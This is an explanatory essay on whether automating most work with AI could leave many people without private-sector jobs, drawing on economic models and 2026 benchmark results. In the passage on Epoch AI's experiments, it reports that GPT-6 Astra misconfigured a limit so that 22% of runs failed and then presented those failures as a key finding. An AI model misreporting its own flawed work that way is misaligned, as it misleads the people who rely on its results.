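# Could automating most productive work leave many people without private-sector jobs?

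## What it would mean to run out of private-sector jobs

Technological unemployment is joblessness that arises when machines take over work faster than people find new uses for their labour. Economists have argued about it for two centuries, mostly about whether it can last. The current argument concerns artificial intelligence (AI). If software and robots come to do most of the tasks that people are now paid for, firms and households might have little reason to hire many people. Some human work would surely remain. The legal scholar John Danaher, in *Are we heading for technological unemployment?*, describes the long-term form as a rise in unemployment from 10% to 70, 80 or 90%. Even a much smaller rise would be serious for the people who lost their jobs.

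### Tasks, wages and the demand for labour

Economists who study automation usually start from the task, a unit of work that a person or machine can perform. A job is a bundle of tasks. An accountant, for example, collects receipts, checks them against the books, files tax returns and calms clients before an audit. Automation means using machines or software for a task that people used to do. Automatic switchboards, for instance, connect calls that operators once connected by hand.

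Automating a task does not determine what happens to the job. If software does the checking, an accountant might spend more time with clients, take on twice as many, or be out of work. Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *There's no such thing as pro-worker AI*, points out that the result depends on buyers, who may respond to lower prices by buying so much more that the trade needs more workers than before.

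Private labour demand is the number of hours of human work that private buyers want to buy at each wage. A café might want 60 hours of waiting staff a week at $15 an hour but only 40 at $20. What a buyer will pay depends on the marginal product of labour, the value that one more hour of work adds. If an extra hour of baking brings a bakery $30 after the cost of flour and fuel, the marginal product of that hour is $30. In a competitive market the wage tends towards this figure, because a rival bakery can profit by offering $25 to a baker who earns $20.

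A worker's reservation wage is the lowest pay for which they will take a job. A parent who would have to spend $12 an hour on childcare, for example, will turn down a job that pays $11. Minimum-wage laws and the costs of employing someone can raise the lowest workable wage further. When a person's marginal product is below that wage in every available job, no private employer has a reason to hire them at a wage they could take.

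The labour share is the part of national income that people receive for work, rather than for owning capital (machines, buildings, software) or land. If a country earns $100 billion in a year and $60 billion of it pays for work, its labour share is 60%.

### Counting people without work

The official meaning of "unemployed" is narrower than the everyday one. In *Concepts and Definitions (CPS)*, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics counts people as employed if they did at least one hour of paid work in the survey week. It counts them as unemployed if they had no job, were available for one, and had actively tried to find one in the previous four weeks. Sending an application counts as an active effort, but just reading job adverts doesn't. People on temporary layoff who expect a recall count as unemployed even if they haven't searched. Everyone else is outside the labour force, including many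 students, pensioners and carers, as well as "discouraged workers", who want a job but have stopped looking because they think there is none for them.

The unemployment rate is the number of unemployed people divided by the labour force, which is the employed and the unemployed together. The employment-to-population ratio is the number of employed people divided by the adult population. According to the textbook page Lumen Learning's *How Economists Define and Compute Unemployment Rate*, the United States had 254.1 million adults in January 2017, of whom 152.1 million were employed, 7.6 million were unemployed and 94.4 million were outside the labour force. The unemployment rate was therefore 4.8% and the employment-to-population ratio 59.9%. If 20 million of the employed had lost their jobs to machines and left the labour force because they saw no prospect of finding another job, the unemployment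 rate would have risen only to 5.4%, while the employment-to-population ratio would have fallen to 52%.

When jobs stay scarce, people stop looking for work, and the official unemployment rate no longer counts them. The employment-to-population ratio is therefore the best single measure of a lasting job shortage. Danaher's 80% unemployment would probably never show up in the official unemployment rate.

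The ratio can fall for reasons other than a shortage of jobs. It falls when a population ages or when more young people study, which is why economists often restrict it to people aged 25 to 54. It also falls when people can afford to stop working and choose to. And it can stay high while hours or pay collapse, because one paid hour a week is enough to count as employed.

It also counts private and public jobs together. Suppose that in a town of 100 adults, 65 work for private employers and 15 work for the state. If private employers let 15 people go and the state hires all of them, the ratio stays at 80%, even though private employers want almost a quarter fewer workers. A private job lasts as long as some buyer finds the work worth its cost, whereas a government may keep funding a public job either because it wants the service or because it wants people to have jobs.

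In *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*, the English economist David Ricardo described how taxes spent on soldiers and sailors in wartime raise the demand for men above what private spending would support. When peace comes, taxpayers go back to buying wine and furniture, the former soldiers compete for the remaining jobs, and wages fall. The boundary between public and private jobs is not always clear. For example, a care worker at a private firm funded by public contracts has a private-sector job by the usual definition, though taxes pay for it.

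### Too few jobs, very low pay, or a smaller share

People who worry about automation can mean three things: that there will be too few jobs, that there will be jobs but they will pay very little, or that workers will receive a smaller share of a growing total income. An invented example shows how much these differ. An island has 100 adults, all of whom want to work. New machines double the value of what the island produces, and prices do not change.

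| | Total income | People in work | Pay per worker | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the machines | $10 million | 100 | $60,000 | 60% |
| Smaller share, higher pay | $20 million | 100 | $90,000 | 45% |
| Too few jobs | $20 million | 60 | $150,000 | 45% |
| Very low pay | $20 million | 100 | $15,000 | 7.5% |

In the case where labour's share falls but pay rises, nobody has lost a job and every worker has had a 50% raise. Labour's share has fallen because the owners' income grew much more, from $4 million to $11 million. People may object to this on grounds of equality or political power, but there is no shortage of work.

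The labour share is also 45% when 40 of the islanders have no job, so it cannot distinguish a society in which workers do well from one in which many people have no work. Danaher lists labour's falling share of US income among the signs that machines are displacing people, but the fall is equally compatible with full employment and rising wages. Average pay can mislead even more. On the island it is highest when 40 people are out of work, because the average leaves them out. When everyone works for $15,000, the employment-to-population ratio is 100%, and the problem shows up only in pay or in the labour share of 7.5%.

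When pay falls very low, the number of jobs can fall too, because people refuse work that pays less than their reservation wage (the lowest pay they would accept) and minimum-wage laws forbid some low-paid work. Economists could therefore agree that machines will lower the value of human work but disagree about whether the result will be poverty wages or too few jobs.

### Two centuries of the same worry

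Ricardo had long believed that machinery was good for workers as well as owners. If a stocking-maker needed fewer hands, the capital that had paid them would employ them elsewhere. He withdrew this view in a chapter added to the third edition of the *Principles* in 1821. His example is a capitalist with £20,000, of which £7,000 is in buildings and tools and £13,000 pays wages each year. Annual profit is £2,000. One year the capitalist sets half the men to build a machine, so they produce only £7,500 worth of food and other necessities instead of £15,000. He takes his usual £2,000 and has £5,500 left for next year's wages. Counting the machine, his capital is still worth £20,000, and his profit has not changed, but he can now employ well under half as many people. Ricardo concluded that workers' hostility to machinery was "not founded on prejudice and error".

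He also hedged the conclusion, because the example assumes that the machine arrives suddenly. He thought that in practice inventions come gradually and mostly affect how new savings are invested, and that the extra saving machines make possible would in time restore the demand for labour. He opposed discouraging machinery because capital would then move abroad and employ nobody at home.

John Maynard Keynes popularized the phrase "technological unemployment" in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930). He called such unemployment "only a temporary phase of maladjustment" and expected people a century later to be four to eight times richer and to share the remaining work, perhaps in a fifteen-hour week. He saw less work as good news because income would keep growing, but his estimate was an average, which does not show who would receive that income.

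The Nobel laureate economist Wassily Leontief was more pessimistic. He noted that until the 1940s, workers had taken part of the gains from machinery as leisure. The US manufacturing week shrank from 67 hours in 1870 to 42 in the mid-1940s, then stopped shrinking. *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?* (Leontief, 1979) warned that this benign, voluntary technological unemployment could now give way to an involuntary kind. Leontief granted that workers could avoid involuntary unemployment by accepting lower and lower wages, which would mean very low pay instead of too few jobs, but he expected a wage cut to delay their replacement by machines only for a while.

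Four years later, Leontief (1983) made his best-known comparison in *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment*, predicting that the role of human workers would shrink as that of farm horses had when tractors replaced them. In the chapter, reprinted in full on the website Fabius Maximus (2015), he likens a pay cut to a cut in a horse's oats. Cutting the oats delays the horse's replacement, but tractors keep improving, and there is a limit to how little a horse can eat. (In Ricardo's chapter, horses replaced farmhands.) Leontief saw one large difference, that people can vote, and he wanted them to use their votes to secure shorter hours and income support.

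His claim covered only workers who follow specific instructions, and he exempted creative imagination as the one faculty that machines seemed unable to replace. The worry has returned with AI without either limit, because AI developers now talk about AGI (artificial general intelligence), meaning AI that can do every economically valuable task that people do. *AI and the Fear of Mass Unemployment* (Polemic Paine, 2026), a sceptical newsletter post, reports the view of Tao Lin, who works on safeguards at the AI company Anthropic. Lin expects nearly everyone to become permanently unemployable and live on government welfare, and thinks AI may match top specialists in nearly all fields by about the end of 2027. This is one employee's forecast, reported second-hand.

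### The lump-of-labour fallacy

Economists' standard reply is that these worries rest on the lump-of-labour fallacy, the mistaken belief that an economy contains a fixed amount of work, so that whatever a machine does is lost to people. According to *LOMPIGHEID*, on the economics blog Angry Bear, the phrase probably goes back to David F. Schloss, who wrote in 1891 about why workers disliked piece-work, or payment by the item. Schloss attributed their dislike to a belief that anyone who worked as hard as possible was taking jobs from the unemployed.

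When a machine takes over a job, the economy does not necessarily end up one job short. If a machine halves the price of shoes, buyers spend some of what they save on other things, such as restaurant meals, and the restaurants hire. *The "AI Job Apocalypse" Is a Complete Fantasy*, a May 2026 essay from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, cites farming, which fell from roughly a third of US employment in the early 20th century to about 2% by 2017 without leaving the former farmhands' descendants idle.

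The a16z essay goes further and claims that the fear of mass joblessness makes sense only if "human wants and ideas suddenly freeze", which does not follow. Andreessen Horowitz invests in technology companies and has an interest in that conclusion, but the argument would be wrong whoever made it. Wants can grow without limit while buyers use machines for the additional work as well as the existing work. Jobs depend on demand for human hours at a wage people can live on, and a growing appetite for goods and services does not guarantee that demand. Leontief had already written that saying a displaced worker must be able to find a place in some other industry is as invalid as saying the same of displaced horses.

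The reply also does not mean that any particular group of workers will find new jobs, or that there will be enough jobs during the transition. Angry Bear's *Hoxie on "Fixed Group Demand Theory" (the "lump of labor")* (2017) reprints a 1917 passage in which the labour economist Robert Hoxie accepted the reply for society as a whole and in the long run, but added that for the workers concerned "there is no society as a whole". For example, a 50-year-old weaver gains little from a job that opens in another city 20 years later.

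Danaher imagines androids that do everything people do, better and for less money. He argues that every rational employer would replace people with them, even if people's wants were unlimited, so his argument does not assume a lump of labour (a fixed amount of work). His conclusion holds if androids are plentiful. If there are too few to do everything buyers want, some work is left for people, and its pay depends on how scarce the androids are.

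## The argument that private demand for labour could run out

In everyday conversation the argument often has a single premise: machines are taking over more and more of the work that people do, so there will be mass unemployment. Danaher points out that the conclusion does not follow, because people who lose one kind of work may find another. To close the gap he adds the premise that displaced workers will have nowhere to go, which many economists reject. "Nowhere to go" bundles several claims together, and it is easier to check them one at a time:

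1. Machines will do most of today's valuable tasks more cheaply than people can.
2. The tasks left to people, old and new, will not occupy everyone at good value.
3. For many people, the value of an hour's work will fall below the wage floor, the lowest pay at which a private job can exist.
4. Neither a lower floor nor extra spending from the gains will close the gap.

If all four are true, many people will have no private-sector job.

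Critics reject different premises. Someone who expects computing power to stay expensive doubts that machines will be cheaper (premise 1). Andreessen Horowitz's point that farmhands' descendants found other work is an objection to premise 2. An economist who expects wages and benefits to adjust until everyone has a job rejects premise 3 or premise 4. "Many" is also vague, since the argument could be right if it means 10% of adults but wrong if it means 80%.

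### Strong and weak versions

In the strong version, machines do every task more cheaply than people can, as Danaher's androids do. The economist Anton Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, expresses this idea with a production function, a formula for what an economy can produce from its inputs. Today output (Y) depends on technology (A), capital (K) and labour (L):

Y = A × F(K, L)

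Firms can keep adding buildings and equipment, but the number of workers grows slowly. Labour is therefore the scarce input, which is why wages have risen alongside a roughly 20-fold rise in output since the Industrial Revolution. If machines (M) can do anything a worker can, the formula becomes:

Y = A × F(K, L + M)

Machines now count as extra workers, and firms can build them quickly. Korinek concludes that wages will fall as machines multiply. The formula alone does not guarantee this, because other capital also grows and raises the value of everyone's work. But it implies that nobody can earn more than it costs to rent a machine that does the same work.

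So even in the strong version, people can find work if they accept low enough pay. If a cleaning robot costs $3 an hour, an office manager will still hire an equally fast cleaner for $2.90. Only a wage floor above $2.90 would keep the cleaner out of the job, so the strong version also depends on a wage floor.

In the weak version of the argument, people keep some tasks, but there is too little of that work to employ everyone at decent pay. Danaher imagines androids that lack one or two human skills. More and more people would then compete for the jobs that use those skills, which would presumably push down pay.

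Simulations that Korinek built with Donghyun Suh give the weak version some support. In one, AI takes over all tasks within 20 years, and wages rise at first but collapse before the last tasks are automated. In another, some tasks always stay with people, and wages keep rising. Korinek adds that wages can fall even in the second scenario if automation outpaces investment in the capital that makes people's remaining work productive. The weak version therefore requires less technical progress than the strong one, but it depends more on how much buyers want the work that only people can do.

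### An invented town of 100 workers

The following town is invented. Each worker earns what an hour of their work is worth.

| Work | Workers | Value of one person's hour | Total per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 20 | $60 | $1,200 |
| Accounts | 20 | $40 | $800 |
| Deliveries | 30 | $25 | $750 |
| Care | 30 | $12 | $360 |

A company then offers machines that do the software, accounts and deliveries, charging $3 for what a person does in an hour. Employers switch, and 70 people look for care work, the only kind the machines cannot do. Households would pay $10 an hour or more for the care that 40 people can provide, 10 more than before. Each extra carer after that does something less useful, and if all 100 people worked in care, the last would add only $4 an hour.

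If the wage floor is $10 an hour, 40 people have private jobs and 60 do not. The 40 earn no more than $10 because so many others would take their jobs at that wage. Without a floor, all 100 can work, but competition pushes pay down to $4. Total wages are $400 an hour either way, compared with $3,110 before the machines came. In this town, the floor determines whether people face too few jobs or very low pay.

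The town as a whole is richer. It still gets $2,750 worth of software, accounts and deliveries every hour, and the machines that do this work cost $210. The remaining $2,540 an hour goes to the machines' owners as profit or to customers as lower prices. Hiring the 60 jobless people at $15 an hour would take $900, about 35% of that $2,540. The other 40 would want $15 too, and raising their pay to match would bring the total to $1,100, or 43%.

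The town can therefore afford to employ everyone. The 60 will have private-sector jobs if people spend enough of the gains on live music, gardeners and restaurants with human waiters, but not if they spend the gains on more software or land. The state could also tax the gains and hire people itself, but those jobs would be public. The example is too pessimistic in one respect, because it holds the value of care fixed while the town gets richer. Households with more money would probably pay more for care, and more than 40 people could then earn $10.

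The price of the machines matters too. If they cost $30 an hour instead of $3, they would replace the software and accounts workers but not the delivery drivers, whose work is worth $25 an hour, so 40 people would lose their old work instead of 70.

### Susskind's model of task encroachment

In *A Model of Technological Unemployment* (2017), the Oxford economist Daniel Susskind models an economy where no kind of work stays beyond machines for good, unlike the invented town, where machines never learn to do care work. He starts from a claim that economists had long relied on, that machines raise the value of the tasks they cannot do. A van, for example, makes a driver's hour worth more. This protects workers only while plenty of tasks remain beyond machines, and Susskind argues that economists kept underestimating what machines would be able to do.

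In 2003 David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane wrote that computers could not readily take over driving, and a limited type of driverless car appeared two years later. In 2015 Autor named identifying a bird from a fleeting glimpse as another hard task, and an app that could do it came out the same year. Susskind thinks these economists went wrong by assuming that machines must follow rules people can spell out. Newer machines can follow rules that no person uses.

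Susskind's model contains two kinds of capital. Traditional capital, such as a van, does tasks that people do not do. Advanced capital, such as driving software, does the same tasks as people. Making any good takes some of each kind of task, so a delivery needs a van and a driver, and the driver can be a person or a program. Susskind assumes that people's advantage over advanced capital grows with the complexity of the good. Firms use whichever is cheaper for each good, so advanced capital does the tasks that either could do for all goods below a single cut-off in complexity, and people do them for the goods above it.

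Buyers in the model spend the same amount on every good, so the cut-off fixes the labour share:

labour share = ψ × (1 − ī)

Here ψ is the part of each good's price that pays for the driver's task, and ī is the fraction of goods for which advanced capital does that task. If ψ is one half, labour receives 40% of income when people do the task for 80% of goods, and 5% when they do it for 10%.

Better vans let drivers produce more and raise their pay in proportion, as optimists expect, without changing the cut-off between the goods people produce and those machines produce without them. Better driving software moves that cut-off, so people crowd into a smaller range of goods and their pay falls relative to the income of capital owners. Susskind calls this task encroachment.

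He then lets people save and invest in advanced capital, which keeps getting more productive. While anyone still has work, the cut-off could stay still only if the stock of advanced capital shrank by just enough to cancel its rising productivity, but rising productivity makes it worth building more. The cut-off therefore moves to the end of the line, wages fall to zero, and capital owners receive all of the income. The result is the same if machines wear out.

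The model shows that such an economy is possible, but its assumptions are strict. It assumes that people never get better at their tasks, no new goods appear, and buyers do not care whether a person or a program did the work. Susskind has since described limits to encroachment, including buyers' preference for a human provider. The model also has no wage floor, so everyone keeps working at whatever wage the market offers. For most of the process people have very low pay, and they lose their jobs only at the end. With a wage floor, they would start losing jobs much earlier.

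One objection, made by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo in 2017, is that when machines make labour plentiful, firms have a reason to create new tasks that people do better. They argued that this separates people from Leontief's horses. Susskind replied that horses became plentiful too, and nobody created a wave of new tasks for them. He thinks the theory doesn't explain what makes people different. He did accept that new goods could rescue workers, if making them requires tasks that people still do better than advanced capital.

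Danaher doubts that new products will bring many jobs, because a digital service can reach the whole world with a small staff, as Instagram and WhatsApp did. That is true of those firms, but people may create jobs elsewhere when they spend the money they save on messaging, just as they may when they spend the money saved on cheaper shoes.

### How much machines can do, and how cheaply, in late 2026

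Premise 1 concerns both ability and cost. AI's ability has grown fastest in computer work whose results a program can check. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) reports that about 1,000 AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) took 30 hours to put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can verify line by line. Their developer, Anthropic, also reported that its model Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, had solved two problems in theoretical physics. Agents can keep trying until a formal proof is right because a computer catches each wrong step at once, but most paid work has no such check.

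In software, a common measure of AI ability is the time horizon, the length of task, in hours of a human expert's time, that an AI can complete at a given success rate. METR, the research organisation behind the measure, explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* why even an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI can do every job. The experts it times are new to each task, so they take longer than someone who already knows the project. Its tasks come mainly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity. They also have clear goals that a program can score, whereas most jobs involve dealing with other people and produce results that no program can score.

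Freelance projects are closer to ordinary paid work. The test in Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* uses 240 real projects from 23 fields, including architecture, data analysis and video animation. Human judges compare each result with what a paid professional delivered. When the index came out, the best AI agent matched or beat the professional on 2.5% of projects. Less than a year later, Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Hinchcliffe puts Fable 5.2, released in November, at 41.3%.

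The index covers only self-contained projects that freelancers do remotely, so that figure does not mean that AI can do 41% of jobs. Progress is also uneven. The Center for AI Safety found that AI could finish in minutes some coding and digital art that would take a person hours, yet still failed at some work that professionals do quickly, such as transcribing music.

The index also allows a rough cost comparison. The professionals' projects were worth over $140,000 in total and took more than 6,000 hours, or roughly $580 and 25 hours each. The Center for AI Safety let Fable 5 spend up to $150 per project. If the model had used the full budget every time, each acceptable project would have cost about $950, because roughly five in six attempts failed. With the same budget and Fable 5.2's success rate, each would cost about $360, well below the professionals' $580.

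Someone still has to sort the good work from the bad. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge to do this, and it passed 17.9% of the projects by OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while human judges passed 6.25%. One of GPT-5.5's submissions included an attractive picture of a bathroom from an image generator, but the 3D model was crude and unfinished.

AI does not always run as cheaply as the $3 machines in the invented town. O'Shei (2026), in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*, reports that Fable 5.2 averaged 45 minutes and $26.54 per task in the tests behind the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a general ranking of AI models. That is about $35 per hour of running time, though the model may do much more in an hour than a person can. O'Shei thinks it suits overnight work, such as analysing legal documents, better than tasks where a person is waiting for an answer.

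Ordinary office work is proving harder to automate completely. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the research group Epoch AI tested AI on its staff's tasks, such as designing graphics and planning research, and judged the results by the standards it sets for employees. The best models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, but a manager would have rejected the work or sent it back for revision every time.

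In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 can usually make an acceptable basic chart in one try, so Epoch now uses AI for part of that step. In a follow-up test of six models, including newer versions of these two, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none met the employee standard. But if one employee who corrects AI drafts can do the work of two, employers may need fewer people long before AI meets that standard.

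Automation of physical work is further behind. Fable 5.2 succeeded on 64.9% of tasks in RoboDojo Sim, a test in which an AI model controls two simulated robot arms. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 29.8%. But Hinchcliffe warns that skill in a simulation is not the same as a fleet of working robots. In 2024 Korinek expected robots that can do any human task to take more than five years, though he thought human-level AI would speed up their design. Until then, people who lose office work could look for jobs in cleaning, building or care, and premise 2 depends on how many of them those trades could employ at good pay.

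Experts disagree about when AI will outperform professionals. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) surveyed AI experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction) in April and May. They forecast whether and when AI would be able to outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI exists. Assuming that it happens, the median expert's date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039, and the median superforecaster's was 2047. Tao Lin forecast a similar milestone for about the end of 2027, roughly two decades earlier.

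The panel answered before much of this year's progress. Before Fable 5's result, the best published score on the Remote Labor Index was about 4%, a tenth of what Fable 5.2 has since achieved. The median expert also predicted that by the end of 2026, AI would be able to complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% reliability. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3.1 hours while the survey was still open.

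The panel's dates are also for a different milestone from premise 1. Machines could do most valuable tasks more cheaply than people well before they beat top professionals in every office occupation. Or they could pass the panel's test before premise 1 is true, because the test leaves out physical work and allows machines to cost up to five times as much as people.

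## Why automating some tasks can raise demand for people in others

Looms, tractors and computers each took over a great deal of human work, yet total employment kept growing. So premise 2 of the argument (that the tasks left to people will not occupy everyone at good value) has been wrong over the long run so far. Economists have several explanations, but each holds only under certain conditions, which AI might not meet.

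### Displacement, productivity and new tasks

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, separate three effects of technology on the demand for labour. When a machine takes over a task, firms need fewer hours of human work for it, which is the displacement effect. If the machine also lowers costs, people can buy more, and firms need more labour for the tasks machines can't do. This is the productivity effect. Technology also creates new tasks that people do better than machines, such as repairing the machines, which is the reinstatement effect.

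Suppose a laundry handles 100 loads a day and pays its workers $20 an hour. Washing a load by hand takes 18 minutes and ironing it takes 12, so a load costs $10. The owner buys a machine that washes a load for $5.90 instead of $6, and cuts the price from $10 to $9.90. Workers lose $600 a day in wages. Customers save $10 a day, which they can spend on more laundry or something else. The other $590 mostly covers the machine's steel, power and financing, though some of it pays the people who build and repair such machines.

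If the machine washes a load for 50 cents instead, the price falls to $4.50 and customers save $550 a day. If they spend those savings on things people make, that pays for nearly as much work elsewhere as was lost. The lower price may also attract new customers, whose shirts need ironing.

Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore worry less about "brilliant" technologies than about "so-so" ones, which are just good enough to replace workers but save little money. Self-service tills are a plausible example, because customers do the scanning that cashiers used to do. Using AI for freelance projects falls in between. If an acceptable project costs about $360 from Fable 5.2 and $580 from a professional, the buyer saves about $220 and the professional loses $580 in income.

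Total pay across the economy is national income multiplied by the labour share, and in Acemoglu and Restrepo's framework automation always lowers the labour share. If the labour share falls from 60% to 57%, total pay rises only if national income grows by more than 5.3%.

New tasks can raise the labour share again. *The race between machines and humans* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2016) describes how railways replaced stagecoaches and cranes replaced dockers, while the same wave of invention created work for engineers, machinists, conductors and managers. It also uses job titles to measure new work. In 2000, about 70% of American software developers had new job titles. Occupations with 10 percentage points more new titles at the start of a decade grew about 5% faster over that decade, and this extra growth accounts for about half of the rise in US employment between 1980 and 2007. This is a correlation,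 however, and occupations that were going to grow anyway, as software was in 1990, probably gain more new titles too.

Acemoglu and Restrepo argued, against Susskind, that a burst of automation tends to correct itself because plentiful labour gives firms a reason to create new tasks. But if automation has become permanently easier to invent relative to new tasks, the economy settles into a state that is worse for workers. Their 2019 estimates suggest that the balance between automation and new tasks had already shifted in the United States. Over the previous three decades, automation displaced workers faster, fewer new tasks appeared and productivity grew more slowly.

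### Why cotton mills hired for a century and then stopped

Whether automation raises or lowers employment in an industry depends heavily on how much more its customers buy. Bessen (2018) studied American cotton, steel and car making in *AI and Jobs*. Output per hour in cotton mills rose nearly 30-fold in the 19th century, but people bought 100 times as much cotton cloth, so the mills needed roughly three times as much labour. The pattern reversed in the 20th century, and the number of production workers making broadwoven cloth fell from over 300,000 in 1958 to 16,000 in 2011. Imports explain part of the fall, especially after the mid-1990s, but Bessen attributes most of the decline in manufacturing jobs to technology and changing demand.

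Bessen explains that in the early 1800s the average adult had one set of clothes. Cheaper cloth let people buy a second set, and later curtains and upholstery. By the mid-20th century most closets were full, so further price cuts sold little extra cloth.

In Bessen's model, employment in an industry is the quantity people buy divided by output per worker. If competition passes every productivity gain on to customers as a lower price, then

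change in employment from 1% higher productivity = (ε − 1)%

where ε is the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. Employment grows if ε is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. Bessen's estimates of ε imply the following effects on jobs.

| Industry | ε early on | Effect on jobs | ε later | Effect on jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton cloth | 2.13 (1810) | +1.13% | 0.02 (1995) | −0.98% |
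| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | +2.49% | 0.16 (1982) | −0.84% |
| Cars | 6.77 (1910) | +5.77% | 0.15 (2007) | −0.85% |

Bessen's estimated demand curves fit the historical record closely, but he had the whole record when he fitted them. Predicting when employment will start to fall is much harder while an industry is still growing.

Bessen disagrees with Acemoglu and Restrepo about how much the size of the productivity gain matters. He points out that productivity in textiles and steel grew at similar rates when those industries were adding jobs and when they were losing them, so a slowdown to "so-so" progress cannot explain why employment began to fall. Both accounts can be right, because Bessen counts jobs in the industry that automates, whereas Acemoglu and Restrepo count jobs everywhere, including restaurant jobs that exist because people spend less on cloth.

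If AI lets one programmer do the work of ten, customers will have to buy ten times as much software to keep every programmer employed. Demand for cotton grew by more than that, though it took decades. Bessen thinks fears of mass unemployment are misplaced and the harder problem will be moving workers between industries. But his formula describes machines that help workers produce more, and he sets aside machines that replace workers completely because such cases have been rare. If AI writes software without any programmer, software sales can grow a hundredfold without employing any programmers.

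### Bottlenecks

Tasks that machines cannot do often become more valuable when machines do the rest. Suppose a wedding video takes one hour of filming and nine of editing, and a filmmaker who earns $50 an hour charges $500. If software does the editing for almost nothing, the filmmaker can make ten videos in the time one used to take. Even if the price falls to $200 a video, the filmmaker now earns about $200 an hour, up from $50.

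Former editors will take up filming too, and the price will fall further unless couples want far more videos. But the same logic applies to an entire economy, where no workers can move in from other trades. If plentiful machines did nine-tenths of the work behind every product for almost nothing, people could spend all their hours on the remaining tenth and produce ten times as much. Every product would still need their work, so they would receive most of the income.

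*Automation, Partial and Full* (Growiec, 2021) models a task with two essential parts, so that no amount of one can fully replace the other. While only people can do one of the parts, human work becomes the scarcer input as machines improve, and labour's share of income climbs towards 100%. Growth eventually stops because people can work only so many hours. Once machines can do both parts, labour's share falls towards zero and growth continues without human work. In the model, better machines therefore raise wages as long as only people can do one essential part, but after that further improvement reduces the value of human work.

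Growiec illustrates this with photography. Kodak automated gradually and employed nearly 145,300 people at its peak, while Instagram had 15 founding staff and needed no human input to share a picture. The comparison makes his point look stronger than it is, because Instagram depends on phones and networks that other companies build. His second example, Amazon's defeat of the bookshop chain Borders, is even weaker. Amazon employs many people to pick, pack and deliver, so its bookselling is better described as partial automation. The theoretical result doesn't depend on either case. It means that rising wages are poor evidence that workers are safe, because wages would also rise just before machines could do the last part of the work.

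### Korinek and Suh's threshold

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model the path from partial to full automation. They break work into very small tasks, such as recalling an economic theory or reading the expressions on students' faces, and rank them by complexity, preferably measured by how much computing power a machine needs to do them. Machines can do every task below a certain level of complexity, the frontier, as well as people can, and only people can do the rest. The frontier rises steadily, and the economy needs all the tasks.

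Suppose the economy needs equal amounts of 110 tasks, and each day brings 100 hours of human work and 1,000 hours of equally good machine work. If machines can't do 30 of the tasks, people can spend only 3.3 hours on each of those, while machines spend 12.5 hours on each of the other 80. Human work is then the bottleneck and earns far more per hour than machine work. When machines can do all but 10 tasks, every task gets 10 hours, whether people or machines do it. If machines then take over some of the last 10, some people have time left over and can use it only for work that machines also do. An hour of human work then earns the same as an hour of machine work.

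In general, labour stops being scarce when the automated share of tasks reaches K / (K + L), where K is the amount of machine work and L the amount of human work. In the example, that is 1,000 / 1,100, or 91%. Korinek and Suh calculate how wages change with the same ratio of machines to people. Wages rise until machines can do about 80% of tasks, then start falling steeply at around 83% and lose about 85% of their value, even though there are still tasks that only people can do.

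Investment raises the share of tasks that machines can be capable of doing before labour stops being scarce. With 10,000 machine-hours instead of 1,000, that share would be 99%. Wages therefore depend on whether owners add machines faster than machines become able to do more tasks.

The outcome also depends on whether there is a limit to how complex human tasks can be. If there is, because a brain can do only so much computation, automation eventually reaches every task and wages collapse however much people save. If there isn't, some tasks always remain for people, but wages can still collapse if the share of those tasks shrinks too fast. With Korinek and Suh's parameters, wages keep growing as long as that share shrinks by less than about 18% a year. This threshold is high because their model economy can expand its stock of machines by 18% a year.

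They simulated four scenarios, starting from an economy in which machines do 61% of tasks.

| Scenario | Tasks that only people can do | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Shrink by 1% a year and never run out | Rise roughly in step with output, about 2% a year |
| AGI in 20 years | Run out after 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before the end |
| AGI in 5 years | Run out after 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
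| Bout of automation | Most go quickly, but a long tail remains | Collapse, then start recovering around year 9 |

When the wage collapses under these parameters, it falls to a little over a third of its starting level. Everyone in the simulations keeps working because the model, like Susskind's, has no wage floor. The bout of automation is the most interesting case for public policy because the shortage of well-paid work is severe but temporary.

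Scarce natural resources make the outlook for wages worse. When Korinek and Suh add a resource in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, and give it 10% of income, wages peak after about 10 years even in the business-as-usual scenario, and labour stops being scarce after 25 years. Faster invention helps because wages, once they have collapsed, equal the productivity of a machine. If AI speeds up research and makes machines more productive, it can raise the wages of the people who work alongside them.

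### Jobs as bundles of tasks

None of these models predicts how many jobs disappear when machines learn a given share of tasks. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because software would read scans better within five or perhaps ten years. According to Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026), American regulators have since cleared more than 500 AI imaging products, and radiologists are in short supply, partly because the population is ageing. Besides reading scans, radiologists check them against patients' histories, decide what is urgent, talk to other doctors and sign the report.

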